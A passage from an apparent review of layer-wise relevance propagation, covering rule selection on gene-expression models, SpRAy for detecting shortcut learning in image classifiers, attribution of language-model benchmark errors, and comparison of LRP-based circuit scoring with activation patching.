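When researchers use a test to choose the rules, the winning combination's score on that test becomes less convincing. Even if several combinations were equally faithful, one would come out ahead by chance, and its score would be too high on average. A method with many adjustable rules also gets more chances at a high score than a method with none. Researchers could avoid both problems by choosing the rules on some cells, testing them on others, and tuning the rival methods with equal care.

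In this case, selection can't explain the whole difference. The weaker of the two LRP variants still beat every other method on all three models. It led by a very large margin on Gemma and scGPT, but was only 3 per cent ahead of integrated gradients on Pythia. Ranking LRP above integrated gradients on Pythia is therefore much less certain than ranking it above gradient × input.

More seriously, selecting rules by their test scores carries any fault in the test over into the explanations. If deleting a gene produces a cell unlike any in the training data, rules may score well because they predict how the model responds to such cells. A second deletion test would have the same fault, so a different kind of evidence is more valuable.

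Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the LRP scores with marker genes, which biologists use to recognise types of cells. They had assembled the list of markers without looking at the models' predictions. LRP ranked the markers far higher than a ranking by gene activity did. When the models had to distinguish 22 subtypes of blood cell, the scores also matched the markers better for correct predictions than for wrong ones. These results make it plausible that the models use real biological signals, though they can't prove that the scores are faithful.

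Another experiment used artificial data with 128 genes, where the researchers knew which genes regulated which others. The model predicted how the activity of all the genes would change after an intervention on one of them. Removing the input that identified the intervention showed that the model relied on it heavily, and the resulting changes in output agreed well with LRP's scores for that input (rank correlation 0.81). The choice of rules hardly mattered in this experiment, as replacing AttnLRP with constant attention weights in one part of the model left the ranking almost the same (correlations of 0.95 to 1.00).

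LRP was less successful at recovering the regulatory network. Scores for the intervention recovered it about as well as the model's predicted changes, which require no attribution method. Scores for the regulating gene's normal activity identified direct targets better than chance, but did not identify whether the regulator raised or lowered them. The model's predictions were only moderately accurate, so LRP's scores may have correctly reflected that the model had not learned the network.

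The conclusion also depended on the choice of control. In one test, the researchers pretended to know only the regulators of the six genes that changed most. LRP's scores clearly beat randomly chosen targets, but not random networks in which each gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections. The scores identified the genes that changed a lot, but not which of them the intervention affected directly.

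### Shortcuts in image classifiers

LRP's best-known discovery is that an image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues reported this in 2019, as Delzer and Bender (2026) recount in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems but relied on unrelated signals. Test accuracy can't reveal such a shortcut if the test pictures contain the same tag.

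One heatmap can reveal a tag, but a network may use the shortcut only for some pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which searches a whole data set. It

1. computes an LRP heatmap for every picture,
2. measures how similar each heatmap is to the others,
3. uses these similarities to represent each heatmap by a few numbers, and
4. groups heatmaps with similar numbers into clusters.

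A person then examines the clusters, each of which may correspond to a different way of reaching the prediction. Delzer and Bender demonstrate this with handwritten zeros. They coloured half of them red and left all the remaining digits white. The heatmaps formed two clear clusters, one where the network relied on colour and one where it relied on shape.

A shortcut that covers the whole picture, such as a colour cast, is hard to see in a heatmap because it overlaps with the object. SpRAy can instead use relevance from a deeper layer, where different channels may represent the colour and the shape. A person still has to tell shortcuts from legitimate features.

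The 2026 study mainly tested methods for correcting such networks after training. Delzer and Bender deliberately made the conditions difficult, using little training data and a very strong link between the shortcut and the class. In one data set, the network had to recognise smiling faces, and a watermark was usually bolder on the smiling ones. LRP heatmaps showed that a bold watermark counted as evidence for a smile, sometimes so strongly that the network ignored the mouth.

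Most correction methods need to know which pictures contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried both the true labels and labels from SpRAy, and found that SpRAy had difficulty with complex features and very rare groups. This matters because the rare pictures, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark, expose the shortcut. The validation data also contained so few of them that choosing a correction method's settings was unreliable.

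Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which changes pictures just enough to reverse the prediction and adds them to the training data. It uses neither relevance scores nor labels for the shortcut. The study supports using explanations to repair networks, but LRP's contribution was to help find the problem.

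### Failures of language models

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether LRP could explain mistakes on ordinary benchmarks, where prompts can be thousands of tokens long. They looked for the first wrong token in each answer and a better alternative, then used AttnLRP to explain the difference between the model's scores for the two. A word's relevance was positive if it favored the mistake and negative if it favored the alternative.

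Many failures don't have such a pair of tokens. Four language models proposed where each answer went wrong, and people checked the cases where at least two models agreed. Replacing the wrong token had to lead to a correct answer, which excluded cases where the answer would have been wrong anyway. The model that produced the answer also had to give the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of its replacement.

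| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable cases | Average prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 tokens |
| GAIA2 | acting as an agent | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 tokens |
| MATH | mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 116 tokens |
| EvalPlus | programming | 270 | 19.6% | 169 tokens |

In total, about 196 of the 926 failures (21 per cent) were usable, so the method could explain at most that share. For most of the usable failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, a heatmap of the input was enough to identify a likely cause. In mathematics, many failures remained unexplained even after Tan and colleagues traced the relevance through the layers.

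The most common pattern was that the model gave too little weight to something important. One prompt asked for a Shakespearean travel plan without any commas. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, produced a comma, and the word "commas" in the instruction provided no evidence against it. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the same word had clearly negative relevance. In other cases, the model gave too much weight to an irrelevant token, such as a fragment of code that it repeated.

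A heatmap may not help with the mathematical failures, because it shows which digits the model used but not how it combined them. After writing that 1.0175 to the power of 20 was about 1.4, the small model gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1. The prompt contained all the relevant numbers, and the mistake was in the calculation.

Two people interpreted these heatmaps, so "explained" means that they found a convincing pattern. A more direct check supports at least some of their interpretations. Hiding the highest-scoring tokens, about two on average, was enough to stop the model from predicting the wrong token. As in all deletion tests, though, hiding words can change a prediction for reasons unrelated to the original mistake.

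Tan and colleagues then traced the same failures through larger models and later stages of training. On IFEval, larger Qwen3 models corrected most of the mistakes. In these models the instructions counted against the wrong token, which they had not done in the smallest model. In a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, the biggest change happened early, between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of training on example answers. Comparisons like these can help check whether a model has improved by using the instructions. All the models had fewer than 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to today's strongest models.

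### Finding the components that matter

The same backward pass can score attention heads and neurons, which helps researchers find a circuit, the small part of a network responsible for a particular behavior. In a standard test, researchers give the model a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which it should continue with "Mary", and try to identify the heads that make it do so.

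Activation patching measures a component's effect on a model's output. It runs the model on two versions of a prompt, copies the component's activation from one run into the other and measures how the output changes. This gives direct causal evidence, but each component needs its own run. Attribution patching is faster because it estimates the effects of all components at once, by multiplying the change in each activation by a gradient. Gradients in deep networks can be noisy, so *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in this calculation with coefficients from LRP.

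Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP, which uses AttnLRP's rules, with activation patching by using both to score all 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 sentences of this kind. The scores had a correlation of 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all the heads was only 0.39, but around 900 of them had almost no effect, so their order meant little. Among the heads that did have an effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the signs always agreed.

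Speed matters more as prompts get longer. On questions about a text, LTP took 129 seconds and activation patching took 5,371 seconds for the same model. But LTP explains the score of only one word, so it misses heads that help only by lowering the scores of rival words. Starting from the difference between two words' scores, as in the study of language-model failures, would include a head's effect on the chosen rival.

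Treating attention weights as constants was especially harmful here. When Jantsch and colleagues kept or removed the highest-scoring components, the total was 29.14 with constant weights and 87.74 with the default weights. This makes sense because treating the weights as constants assigns no relevance to how a head selects which token to copy from.

### Trained selectors and large models

None of these comparisons on transformers includes L2X, INVASE, REAL-X or Hide&Seek. Chen, Jethani, Oosterhuis, Ellinson and their colleagues tested selectors like these mainly on synthetic data, tabular data, small images, chest X-rays and film reviews. Their results can't be compared with AttnLRP's because the models, inputs and metrics differ. FastSHAP comes closest to filling this gap, since researchers have applied it to vision-language models, but it estimates Shapley values rather than selecting inputs.

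LRP and L2X could be compared directly on a large language model with a deletion test, because an L2X selector's weights rank the inputs, as relevance scores do. The selector would first have to train on many of the model's outputs, and a fair test would account for that training and check for leakage. Without such a test, LRP's results on large language models give no reason to rank it above or below L2X.
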